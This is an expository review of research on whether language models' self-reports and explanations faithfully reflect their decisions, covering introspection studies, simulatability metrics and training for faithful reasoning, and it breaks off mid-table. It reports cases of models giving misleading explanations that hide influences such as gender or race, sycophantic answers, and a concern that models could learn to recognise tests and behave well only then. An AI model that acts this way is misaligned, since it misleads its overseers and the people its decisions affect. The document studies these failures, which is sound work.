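Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models on preferences that common sense couldn't predict, and asked about them with no examples in view. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differ on the same five attributes, and each attribute has a random weight between −100 and 100. If $o_i$ is the value of option $o$ on attribute $i$, rescaled so that attributes are comparable, and $w_i$ is the character's weight, the character picks the option with the higher total:

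$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

Here is a made-up choice with three attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attribute | Weight | Condo A | Condo B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling height | −60 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −54 | −12 |
| Natural light | 80 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40 | 24 |
| Quiet | 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | | | | −2 | 28 |

Macbeth chooses B mainly because of its lower ceiling, which gives it an advantage of 42 points and more than makes up for its poorer light. Few people would guess that reason, because most buyers presumably like high ceilings. "B is quieter" would be a plausible explanation, but quiet gives B an advantage of only 4 points.

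The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each character. The training data never contained the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices per character. Because the models might not have learned the intended weights exactly, the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best fit the new choices.

To collect the reports, they gave the models ten more pairs of options per character. They asked how heavily the model was weighting each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, and told it not to give its decision. Every choice and every report had its own context, so the models could not infer their weights from their earlier choices. The table gives the correlations:

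| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and actual weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Actual weights and reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Actual weights and reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Actual weights and reports after further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models had not learned the characters' preferences, so their reports show how accurate guesses based on common sense would be. Their near-zero correlations rule out common sense as the main explanation for the trained models' success. With a correlation of 0.54, the trained models' reports still accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights.

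For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The models therefore improved at reporting weights they had not been trained to report. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found in similar studies of people is about 0.80.

Training on reports also raised the correlation for 100 new characters, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The models' choices for these characters were based only on existing common-sense assumptions, for example about what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the same assumptions could shape both the choices and the reports. Some of it may also come from learning how to use the scale.

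### Learning a task without being able to describe it

A 2026 study posted on an online forum had much less encouraging results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to solve tasks without writing any reasoning, then asked them to explain their answers and the rules. One task was an invented board game on a 4×4 grid where a piece can capture only from certain "hot" squares. The models learned to play it, but their explanations didn't improve. The models made up rules, such as one requiring a hot square between the two pieces. Their explanations of chess moves didn't improve with training either.

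The models could often explain a task in which they sorted numbers into increasing order, but that is the most obvious way to sort a list. In another task, they had to look up two numbers and combine them to find a colour, and the instructions didn't say how to combine them. When the rule was addition, the models often stated it correctly, but they had done so about as often before any training, which suggests they were guessing rather than reporting how they found the colour.

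These tasks required more from an explanation than those of Plunkett and colleagues, whose prompts named all five attributes and asked only for numbers. A model explaining the board game had to come up with the idea of a hot square itself. The models' training was narrow, and they often did worse when the researchers changed a task slightly. Long training on chess also damaged the models' ability to write coherent explanations. The study therefore doesn't show that larger or more broadly trained models would fail.

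In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found that a model can learn to choose correctly long before it can report why. They repeated the experiment with random weights on open Qwen3 models, training them only on choices. After 1,000 training steps, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 steps would have concluded that the model could barely describe its preferences.

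Model size also mattered in a comparison of five Qwen3 models. All five learned to choose well, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report the new weights. The reports from the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with the weights, which Atkinson and colleagues could not explain. Both models in the forum study had 20 billion parameters or fewer, which may partly explain why they failed.

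The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if the preference is stored in layers early enough for later ones to put it into words. The 14-billion-parameter model reported its preference weights badly when they trained all 40 layers, but much more accurately when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

They also tested whether choices and reports depend on the same parts of the network. They built 32 pairs of models that had learned the same preferences and chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported its preferences accurately. They then estimated how much each of the newly trained parts contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means the two tasks used the parts in the same proportions, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. Switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task also restored much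 more of the other task in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones.

This is good evidence that accurate reports in this experiment shared a cause with the choices, rather than coming from a separate habit that happened to match them. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score for a single model wouldn't show that its reports were inaccurate.

### Whether an accurate report requires introspection

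Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that accurate reports are not enough to establish introspection, by which they mean a capacity to inspect one's own internal states. They set two conditions:

- *Privileged access.* The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone.
- *Second-order computation.* The model must represent something about its own representations, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". Using the representations is not enough. A model that labels a film review positive uses its internal representation of sentiment, but nobody would call that introspection.

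Singh and colleagues then re-examined experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model examples from each group, and asked it to classify new sentences. The model did well, which suggested that it could detect its own activations. But when Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input representations alone, before the network's layers had processed them, the classifiers did as well as the model or better. The model could therefore have succeeded by using what the sentences in each group had in common, as GPT-4 could have done with ArticulateRules.

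In another experiment, models predicted how strongly they believed a fact when the prompt contradicted it, for instance with the claim that the capital of France is Rome. The answers fell into three categories. Llama 3 70B correctly predicted the strength of its belief in the true fact 46% of the time and in the false one 54% of the time. A classifier given only the representations of "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%.

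A third experiment examined models that seemed to detect when researchers had altered their activations. Singh and colleagues added cases where they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported that their activations had been altered in these cases too. The models couldn't reliably tell the two situations apart even when the researchers offered both as options. They may only have been detecting that something was unusual.

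None of these experiments tested the models that Plunkett and colleagues trained. Singh and colleagues credit that study with strong controls against inferring the weights from the input, but they caution that the models' reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. Plunkett and colleagues raise the similar possibility that training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth also taught it to say that Macbeth dislikes high ones, without introspection.

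An accurate explanation is faithful whether or not it meets the second condition. Stored self-knowledge could be enough for a model to describe its general policy, such as how heavily it usually weighs a degree when screening résumés. That knowledge would be less reliable for explaining the decision on a particular applicant. If the word "women's" changed the label on one résumé, a model that relied on stored self-knowledge would still cite the degree.

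### Training models to explain the effect of a hint

Researchers can also train models to explain individual answers if they can find out by experiment what affected each answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used exam questions with an added line such as "Hint: A". They recorded the model's answers with and without the hint, which differed for about half of the questions. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

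The trained copy of Qwen3-8B gave a completely correct explanation for 83.4% of new questions. Without this training, the figure was 8.9%, mainly because the model rarely predicted that its answer would change. So models may be able to learn to report hints, even though earlier studies found low rates of acknowledging them.

To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same explanations of Qwen's answers, and it scored 58.1%. Because both models had the same training examples, this comparison is better evidence of an advantage than accuracy alone, although Qwen might also be better at the task. The advantage also appeared in two other tasks, in which models predicted the effects of altering activations and described what certain patterns of activation represent. In the description task, however, Llama 3 8B described the activations of the closely related Llama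 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did. The advantage may therefore come from having similar activations, which closely related models can share.

There is a complication. The training data describe the original model, but training also changes how the copy answers questions. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, investigated whether a trained model's explanations describe its old behaviour or its new behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original answers while discouraging it from changing those answers. If $q$ is a question about the effect of a cue, $e$ the correct explanation for the original model, $x$ an ordinary input and $y$ the answer to it, they minimised

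$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $p_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $p$ the current model's. The first term rewards correct explanations. The second penalises changes in the answers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Some answers changed anyway. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B either way. Removing the hint would then change the original model's answer but not the trained model's, so the correct explanation differs between them. On new inputs with this kind of difference, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% when the cue was a system prompt asking the model to judge the author of a personal story, and 63% when the cue was a user's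 stated role in a request that the model might refuse. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one.

The changed model correctly explained its own answers to the exam questions about 88% of the time. When the researchers trained another copy of the original model to explain those same answers, it was right 78.5% of the time, which suggests the result isn't only because the new behaviour is easier to explain. In another test, they taught a model answers to nonsense questions without giving it any explanations of them. It correctly explained the effect of hints on 90.5% of those questions, while a model that had never seen the questions did no better than chance.

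These findings are evidence against the model having memorised a fixed description of itself, but they can be explained without second-order computation. To say what would happen without the hint, a model could work out its answer while ignoring the hint, then compare that with the answer it gives with the hint. Its explanations would then change along with its behaviour. Changes to the activations that affected the answer usually affected the explanation in the same direction (correlation 0.89), which fits this account. An explanation produced this way would be just as useful to someone who wants to know whether the hint mattered.

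A bigger limitation is that the question names the cue. The biased screener could learn to answer "Would the label change if the women's chess club were removed?", but a rejected applicant would have to suspect that the chess club mattered before asking. Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each model on a single type of cue, so their results don't show whether the skill carries over to other types. The training works only if the cue changes the model's behaviour in some cases and not in others. A model that refuses almost every harmful request, whoever is asking, would learn to answer that the user's role makes no difference.

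## Whether explanations help an observer predict other labels

The models that learned to explain the effect of a hint could do so only when the question named the hint. In a more open test, an observer reads the model's explanation and predicts its label on a similar input. Suppose the screening model rejects an applicant, and its explanation is that she has no computer science degree. An observer would expect it to accept the same résumé with that degree added. If the model rejects that résumé too, the explanation was misleading. Researchers measure how much explanations improve simulatability, the observer's ability to make such predictions.

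### Explanations that give away the label

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, were the first to apply this idea to explanations in ordinary prose. Their observer, a small language model called T5-Base, predicted the label for the same input the explanation was about. That made the test too easy, because an explanation can restate the label. They estimated that even explanations written by people revealed the answer about 85% of the time for a set of common-sense questions and 97% of the time for e-SNLI.

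They corrected for this by splitting the explanations into two groups. An explanation "leaks" if the observer can predict the label from the explanation alone, without the input. For input $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the observer predicts the label correctly from the input and the explanation together, and 0 otherwise. Let $b_i$ be the same for the input alone. If $G_1$ is the group of $n_1$ leaking explanations and $G_0$ the group of $n_0$ others, the leakage-adjusted score is

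$$\mathrm{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i \in G_0}(a_i - b_i) + \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i \in G_1}(a_i - b_i)\right)$$

Both groups count equally, so the leaking explanations can't dominate the score just because there are more of them.

Before the correction, the observer was right on 92% of the common-sense questions with one model's explanations and 90% with the human ones. After it, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations didn't reflect this difference. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the label.

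### Predicting answers to new questions

An explanation can't give away the label so easily if the observer has to predict a different one. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested explanations on related questions. If a model says eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say penguins can fly too. In a real example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork, but then said pork belly was not hard to find there.

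For each explanation, language models wrote several related questions. Human judges then decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. Let $C$ be the set of questions with an implied answer, $h(x')$ the implied answer to question $x'$, and $f(x')$ the model's actual answer. The precision of the explanation is the share of matches:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = f(x')\big]$$

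On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Whether the model explained itself before or after answering made no clear difference. As a check, Chen and colleagues made a model explain the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect bad explanations.

Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (about 0.01). People's ratings correlated with one another at 0.39, so noise in the ratings doesn't explain the near-zero correlation. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people like may not make the explanations more predictive.

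A precision of 80% is hard to interpret, however, because the study didn't measure how often observers would have been right without the explanation. Some questions also require knowledge that the explanation can't supply. In one case, a model compared the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the observer had to predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict this, the observer would need to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

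### A test with 18 models

Mayne and colleagues measured how well an observer could predict a model's other labels with and without the explanation. They turned seven datasets into questions with two possible labels, about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, whether an employee will leave, whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a bank customer took up an offer, and what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. One question described a married woman aged 18 to 30 in an entry-level research job with low pay and three to five years at the company, and asked whether she was likely to leave soon.

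The researchers paired each description with a similar one and took 1,000 pairs from each dataset. In six of the datasets, the second description came from the same dataset and differed from the first in at most two features, such as education and length of service. The crash dilemmas needed a separate procedure. Eighteen models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families labelled the descriptions and explained their labels.

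Five language models, four of them also among the 18, acted as observers. Each saw the first description, the label it had received and the second description, and predicted the second label both with and without the explanation. Because the observers saw the first label both times, restating it in the explanation gave them no new information.

If $A_0$ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

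$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

If the explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 33% of the improvement needed for perfect prediction. A rise from 0.80 to 0.90 would be a gain of 50%, because only 0.20 of improvement was possible. A negative gain means that the observers did better without the explanations.

All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The last column below shows how often all five observers were wrong when they had the explanation, which Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading unfaithfulness:

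| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
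| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Model size mattered mainly among the small models. The gain rose with every increase in size in the Qwen family, but Gemma 3 4B scored slightly higher than Gemma 3 27B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. Letting models reason for longer made little difference. In the Qwen models, explanations given to the user helped observers more than the chain of thought, which was about five times as long.

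The gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the crash dilemmas, where several small models had negative gains. Gemma 3 12B's gain there was −30.4%, so an observer who relied on its explanations would have predicted its choices less accurately than one who ignored them.

Some errors were unavoidable because the models didn't always give the same label to the same input. For Qwen 3 32B, an observer who always predicted the model's most common label for each input would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, the highest possible. The actual gain was 35.6%, less than half of that.

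### When an explanation misleads every observer

In one crash dilemma, a car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside the car, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping the current course is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Both choices would have killed the men, but GPT-5.2 had not given gender as a reason in its explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and also reversed its choice when the genders were swapped. Each model answered each version only once, so either reversal could be partly random, although both models made the same one.

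In another pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married executive earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced executive who was otherwise the same, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Changing two features at once can reveal how they interact, but it makes individual failures like this one harder to diagnose, because either feature or both could have changed the prediction.

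Across the income questions, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues suggest that most failures come from difficulty explaining how the relevant features combine, rather than from concealed social bias. The averages are consistent with this suggestion, but an employer would still want to know about a case like that of the two executives.

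The share of highly misleading explanations includes every case in which all five observers were wrong with the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it. It therefore doesn't directly measure how often explanations caused errors.

### Swapping in another model's explanation

An explanation might help observers only because it contains general information about the task. If a model writes that new employees often leave, an observer learns something about employees whether or not that fact influenced the label. An explanation might also make observers more confident that the label will stay the same, as any persuasive argument for the original label could. In cases where the label stayed the same, the observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them.

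To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same label to the same input. They excluded observers from the family of the model that wrote the explanation, and used only the top three models in each family. If explanations helped only through general information or persuasion, the substitutes should have helped as much as the originals.

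| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations helped observers more than the substitutes did in every family, and the uncertainty intervals for the differences all excluded zero. But the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what helped the observers was not specific to the model whose labels they were predicting.

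One pair illustrates the specific part. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new, poorly paid sales employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude emphasised her low salary and junior position for someone of her age and education. In the second description, she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's second label correctly when they had that model's own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

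Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence of privileged access, but the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Each substitute explanation came from a model explaining its own label, not from an outsider explaining the first model's behaviour from its inputs and outputs. An outsider who had studied hundreds of GPT-5.2's labels might also have found that it weighs length of service heavily. A stronger test would give another model those labels and ask it to explain them.

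With reasoning turned off, the advantage was still 8.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 3.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't depend entirely on a model being able to reread its private reasoning. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models may inspect their own decision process, or may have learned facts about their own behaviour during training. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it doesn't meet the conditions for introspection that Singh and colleagues set.

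### Predicting a label without describing the mechanism

An explanation can help an observer predict labels even if it gives the wrong cause. Suppose the screening model penalises applicants who graduated recently, but its explanations cite a lack of work experience. Recent graduates usually have little experience, so an observer who believed the explanations would predict most labels correctly. Only an unusual résumé, such as one from someone who worked for 20 years before university, would reveal the error.

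Mayne and colleagues' test probably includes few such résumés, because they took their pairs from real data. They did so because changing one concept at a time, as Matton and colleagues had done, gave them impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. Real pairs give a better idea of how well explanations predict the labels that users will encounter, although artificial pairs are better for separating causes that normally occur together.

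A faithful explanation can also fail to help an observer predict other labels. As Chen and colleagues note, a complete list of a network's parameters would describe its computation perfectly, but nobody could use it to predict a label. In one of the crash dilemmas, GPT-5.2 explained that the two outcomes were equivalent and that it had chosen between them arbitrarily. That may have been true, but the researchers couldn't test it with a single prediction. They would have had to ask the model the same question many times.

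The gain also depends on the observer. With explanations, the three weaker observers in the study improved by 11 to 12 percentage points, and the two stronger ones by about 5. Normalizing removes only part of this difference. The stronger observers' accuracies imply normalized gains of 23% to 24%, compared with 33% to 36% for the weaker ones. A more capable observer can predict more labels correctly without explanations, so the same explanations could get a lower score as observers improve.

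A reliable prediction may be enough for a rejected applicant who wants to know which changes would alter the label. An auditor investigating age discrimination also needs to know whether the model penalises inexperience or youth, even if the two explanations predict almost the same labels.

### Training models to write predictive explanations

If an observer can check explanations automatically, developers can also use the results as a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models in this way, mainly gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The method repeats four steps:

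1. The model answers a question and a related version of it, writing a chain of thought each time.
2. A second model reads the first question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the related version.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads to a correct prediction.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more probable and the unsuccessful reasoning less probable.

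In one setting, the first question contained a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the related version left it out. The second model therefore had to work out from the reasoning whether the cue had changed the answer. Hase and Potts scored it with the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the second model detected the cue's effect when the cue had changed the answer. The false positive rate (FPR) is how often it reported an effect when there was none. A model can't get a high score by attributing every answer to the cue.

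The main reported improvement was 35 points. With gpt-oss-120b, the score rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets of language, ethics and law questions. On SNLI, the second model detected 87% of influential cues, up from 12%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. Prompting for more faithful reasoning was much less effective.

The training didn't aim to stop models from following cues. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and gave reasons that didn't mention her opinion. After training, its answer was still sycophantic, but a reader could see why, because it wrote in its reasoning that eating the doughnut was wrong but that it would adjust its answer to match her view.

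The second setting used a wider range of related questions, such as the same question about a different subject or one asking for the least instead of the most. Here the second model's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from more informative reasoning.

Hase and Potts found that training generalised well to new cues that favoured an answer, but much less well to cues against one. When a note marked an option as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. Training in one setting didn't improve results in the other, and accuracy on the questions usually fell by 1 or 2 points. Developers may therefore need training examples for each kind of influence they want the reasoning to reveal, which is a serious limitation if they don't know which influences to look for.

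### Self-consistency as the goal

Counterfactual simulation training rewards agreement between a model's reasoning and its answers to other inputs, without examining the network. Parcalabescu and Frank would call this agreement self-consistency and consider it weaker than faithfulness. In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should aim directly for self-consistency.

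Their argument starts from how developers usually train language models, which is by scoring each answer separately. Some faults can't be seen in a single answer. An assessment that agrees with the user may look reasonable until the model gives the opposite assessment to a user with the opposite view. Pres and colleagues therefore propose scoring related answers together. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the model's answers to related inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, a function $\phi$ equals 0 when the answers are consistent and −1 when they aren't. One version of the training objective is

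$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary objective, which rewards good individual answers, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of consistency. For explanations, $x_2$ could be the original input with a change to whatever the explanation called decisive, and $\phi$ would check whether the new label is the one the explanation implies. (Asking the model to write $x_2$ itself gives a self-generated counterfactual.)

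Checking whether two answers are consistent is often easier than specifying the right answer to either. It often needs no external source of truth, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the mechanism inside the network. Pres and colleagues think a model that could consistently explain its own behaviour would be worth having in high-stakes settings even if it were somewhat less accurate.

Training can make a model consistent in two ways. If a screening model's explanations state that gender doesn't affect its decisions when it does, training could correct the explanations or remove gender's effect on the decisions. Either would make the model consistent, but only the second would remove the bias. Pres and colleagues treat both as useful, calling the first self-description and the second self-alignment. A developer has to decide which one to train for, and can't do so from the consistency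 score alone.

They also acknowledge that a model could satisfy the objective with useless answers. A screener that rejected everyone and said so would never contradict itself, so they keep $\mathcal{L}$ in the objective. More worryingly, strong pressure for consistency could lead a model to develop a stable representation of itself, which might help it recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Pres and colleagues reply that models which describe themselves reliably should be easier to oversee, and that deception is harder to sustain across many related checks. The point about deception depends on the checks covering the situations where the model would behave differently.

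## Writing the explanation before or after the label in the same context

Someone who asks a model for a label and an explanation in the same context must choose which the model writes first. The order determines which text can influence the other, so it might affect how faithful the explanation is. Researchers have compared the two orders since 2018, and neither has been consistently better.

### What each order lets the model do

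In predict-then-explain, the model writes the label first, so the explanation cannot affect it. The model still has access to the activations that produced the label, and could use them to write the explanation, but it could also write the reasons that usually accompany that label without using them.

In explain-then-predict, the explanation $Z$ comes first and becomes an input to the label $Y$:

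$$Z = g_\theta(X, U_Z), \qquad Y = f_\theta(X, Z, U_Y)$$

As before, $X$ is the prompt and the $U$ terms stand for other influences, such as randomness. The label can now depend on the explanation, but it can also depend directly on $X$, so the model can ignore what it has just written. The explanation also gives reasons for a label that the model hasn't written yet. It can be accurate if the model already favours a label for those reasons, or if the model then uses them to choose the label.

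The order also affects when chance influences the label. Suppose the model, given only the résumé, assigns a probability of 0.6 to "no" and 0.4 to "yes", and the system picks the label at random in those proportions. In predict-then-explain, it writes "yes" in about four runs out of ten and then has to explain a "yes". The explanation will probably list the candidate's strengths and omit that "no" was more likely. In explain-then-predict, chance can influence the label earlier, through the content of the explanation. If the first sentence happens to be about the missing degree, "no" may become almost certain. In both cases, the applicant reads a confident explanation even though the two labels had similar probabilities given the résumé alone.

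### Early comparisons

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) introduced both orders, along with a dataset of the same name that adds human-written explanations to about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs. The models were small networks trained for this task, not large language models. In the label-first version, a classifier chose the label and another part of the network wrote an explanation starting from that label. In the explanation-first version, one network wrote the explanation and a separate network chose the label from the explanation alone.

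| Version | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | – |
| Label first | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation first | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

(Attention lets a network focus on particular input words as it writes.) The researchers graded by hand a sample of explanations from the first 100 test pairs. They selected the label-first version for accurate labels and the others for explanations close to the human ones, so the versions differed in more than order. An explanation counted as correct if it gave a good reason for the label, whether or not the network used that reason.

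Camburu and colleagues argue that when the explanation-first version gives a correct label, it is more likely to have done so for the right reasons. This is plausible for their design, because the second network chose the label from the explanation alone. The argument doesn't apply to a language model that can still see the original sentences when it chooses the label.

In another of their experiments, a network that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 66 of 100 labels right, while a similar network wrote correct explanations for about 7. Words such as "nobody" appear mostly in contradictions, so a network can often guess the label without comparing the sentences. A label-first model could use this shortcut and then write a sensible explanation that doesn't mention it.

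Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared the orders in large language models. Their prompts contained worked examples with explanations before the answers, after them, or not at all. On e-SNLI, the models' accuracy was:

| Model | No explanations | Explanation first | Label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (175 billion parameters) | 44.0% | 39.3% | 43.4% |
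| GPT-3 | 43.3% | 40.4% | 48.7% |
| InstructGPT | 56.8% | 41.8% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1% | 75.6% | 69.4% |

Writing the explanation first made three of the models less accurate and the most capable one more accurate. The results also varied considerably with the choice of worked examples.

Ye and Durrett then used short made-up texts that let a program check every explanation. One text stated who was a student and who spent time with whom, and the question was "Who hangs out with a student?" When InstructGPT explained first, 73% of its explanations were true to the text and 65% supported its answer. When it answered first, 52% were true to the text and 95% supported its answer. The other three models showed the same pattern.

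A likely reason is that no true explanation can support a wrong answer to these questions, so a model that has already answered wrongly must either contradict its answer or say something false. The published figures imply that about 92% of InstructGPT's wrong answers came with a false explanation when it answered first, and about 42% when it explained first. On harder questions about several paragraphs of text, however, explanations written after the answer were both less often true and less likely to support it.

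### Which order gives more faithful explanations?

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to label 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to score the importance of every word. They tested the scores by removing words and asking for the label again. If $f(x)$ is the model's confidence score for a sentence, $x_{-k}$ is the sentence without its $k$ most important words, and $x_k$ contains only those words, two of the basic measures are

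$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_k)$$

The explanation scores well if removing the words lowers the confidence a lot (high comprehensiveness) and keeping only those words lowers it only a little (low sufficiency). The researchers averaged these measures over different numbers of words. They also scored two standard methods that don't use the model's explanation. Occlusion removes one word at a time and records the change in confidence, while LIME removes random groups of words and estimates each word's effect.

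| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness, explanation first | Comprehensiveness, label first | Sufficiency, explanation first | Sufficiency, label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's explanation | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

No method clearly did best across all the measures. ChatGPT's label-first explanations seem more faithful than its explanation-first ones, but occlusion and LIME also scored better with the label-first prompt, which had probably made the labels more sensitive to missing words. Removing a single word left the confidence score unchanged for 83% of words when the explanation came first, compared with 55% when the label came first. Huang and colleagues warn that two prompts effectively create two different models, so explanations from one aren't directly comparable with explanations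 from the other.

ChatGPT also wrote the confidence scores as part of its answer, usually as round numbers such as 0.8. *Can LLMs Faithfully Explain Themselves in Low-Resource Languages?* (Mehrazar, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) instead measured confidence using the probabilities of the label tokens. Four models sorted 300 Persian texts into six emotions and listed the five most influential words in each text. The models then labelled the five words alone, and the text with those words blanked out. Because the models were overconfident, the researchers rescaled the probabilities to match the models' accuracy on a separate set of texts.

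In each cell below, the label-first result comes before the explanation-first one. Confidence changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Confidence lost without the words (higher is better) | Confidence lost with only the words (lower is better) | Label changed without the words (higher is better) | Label changed with only the words (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
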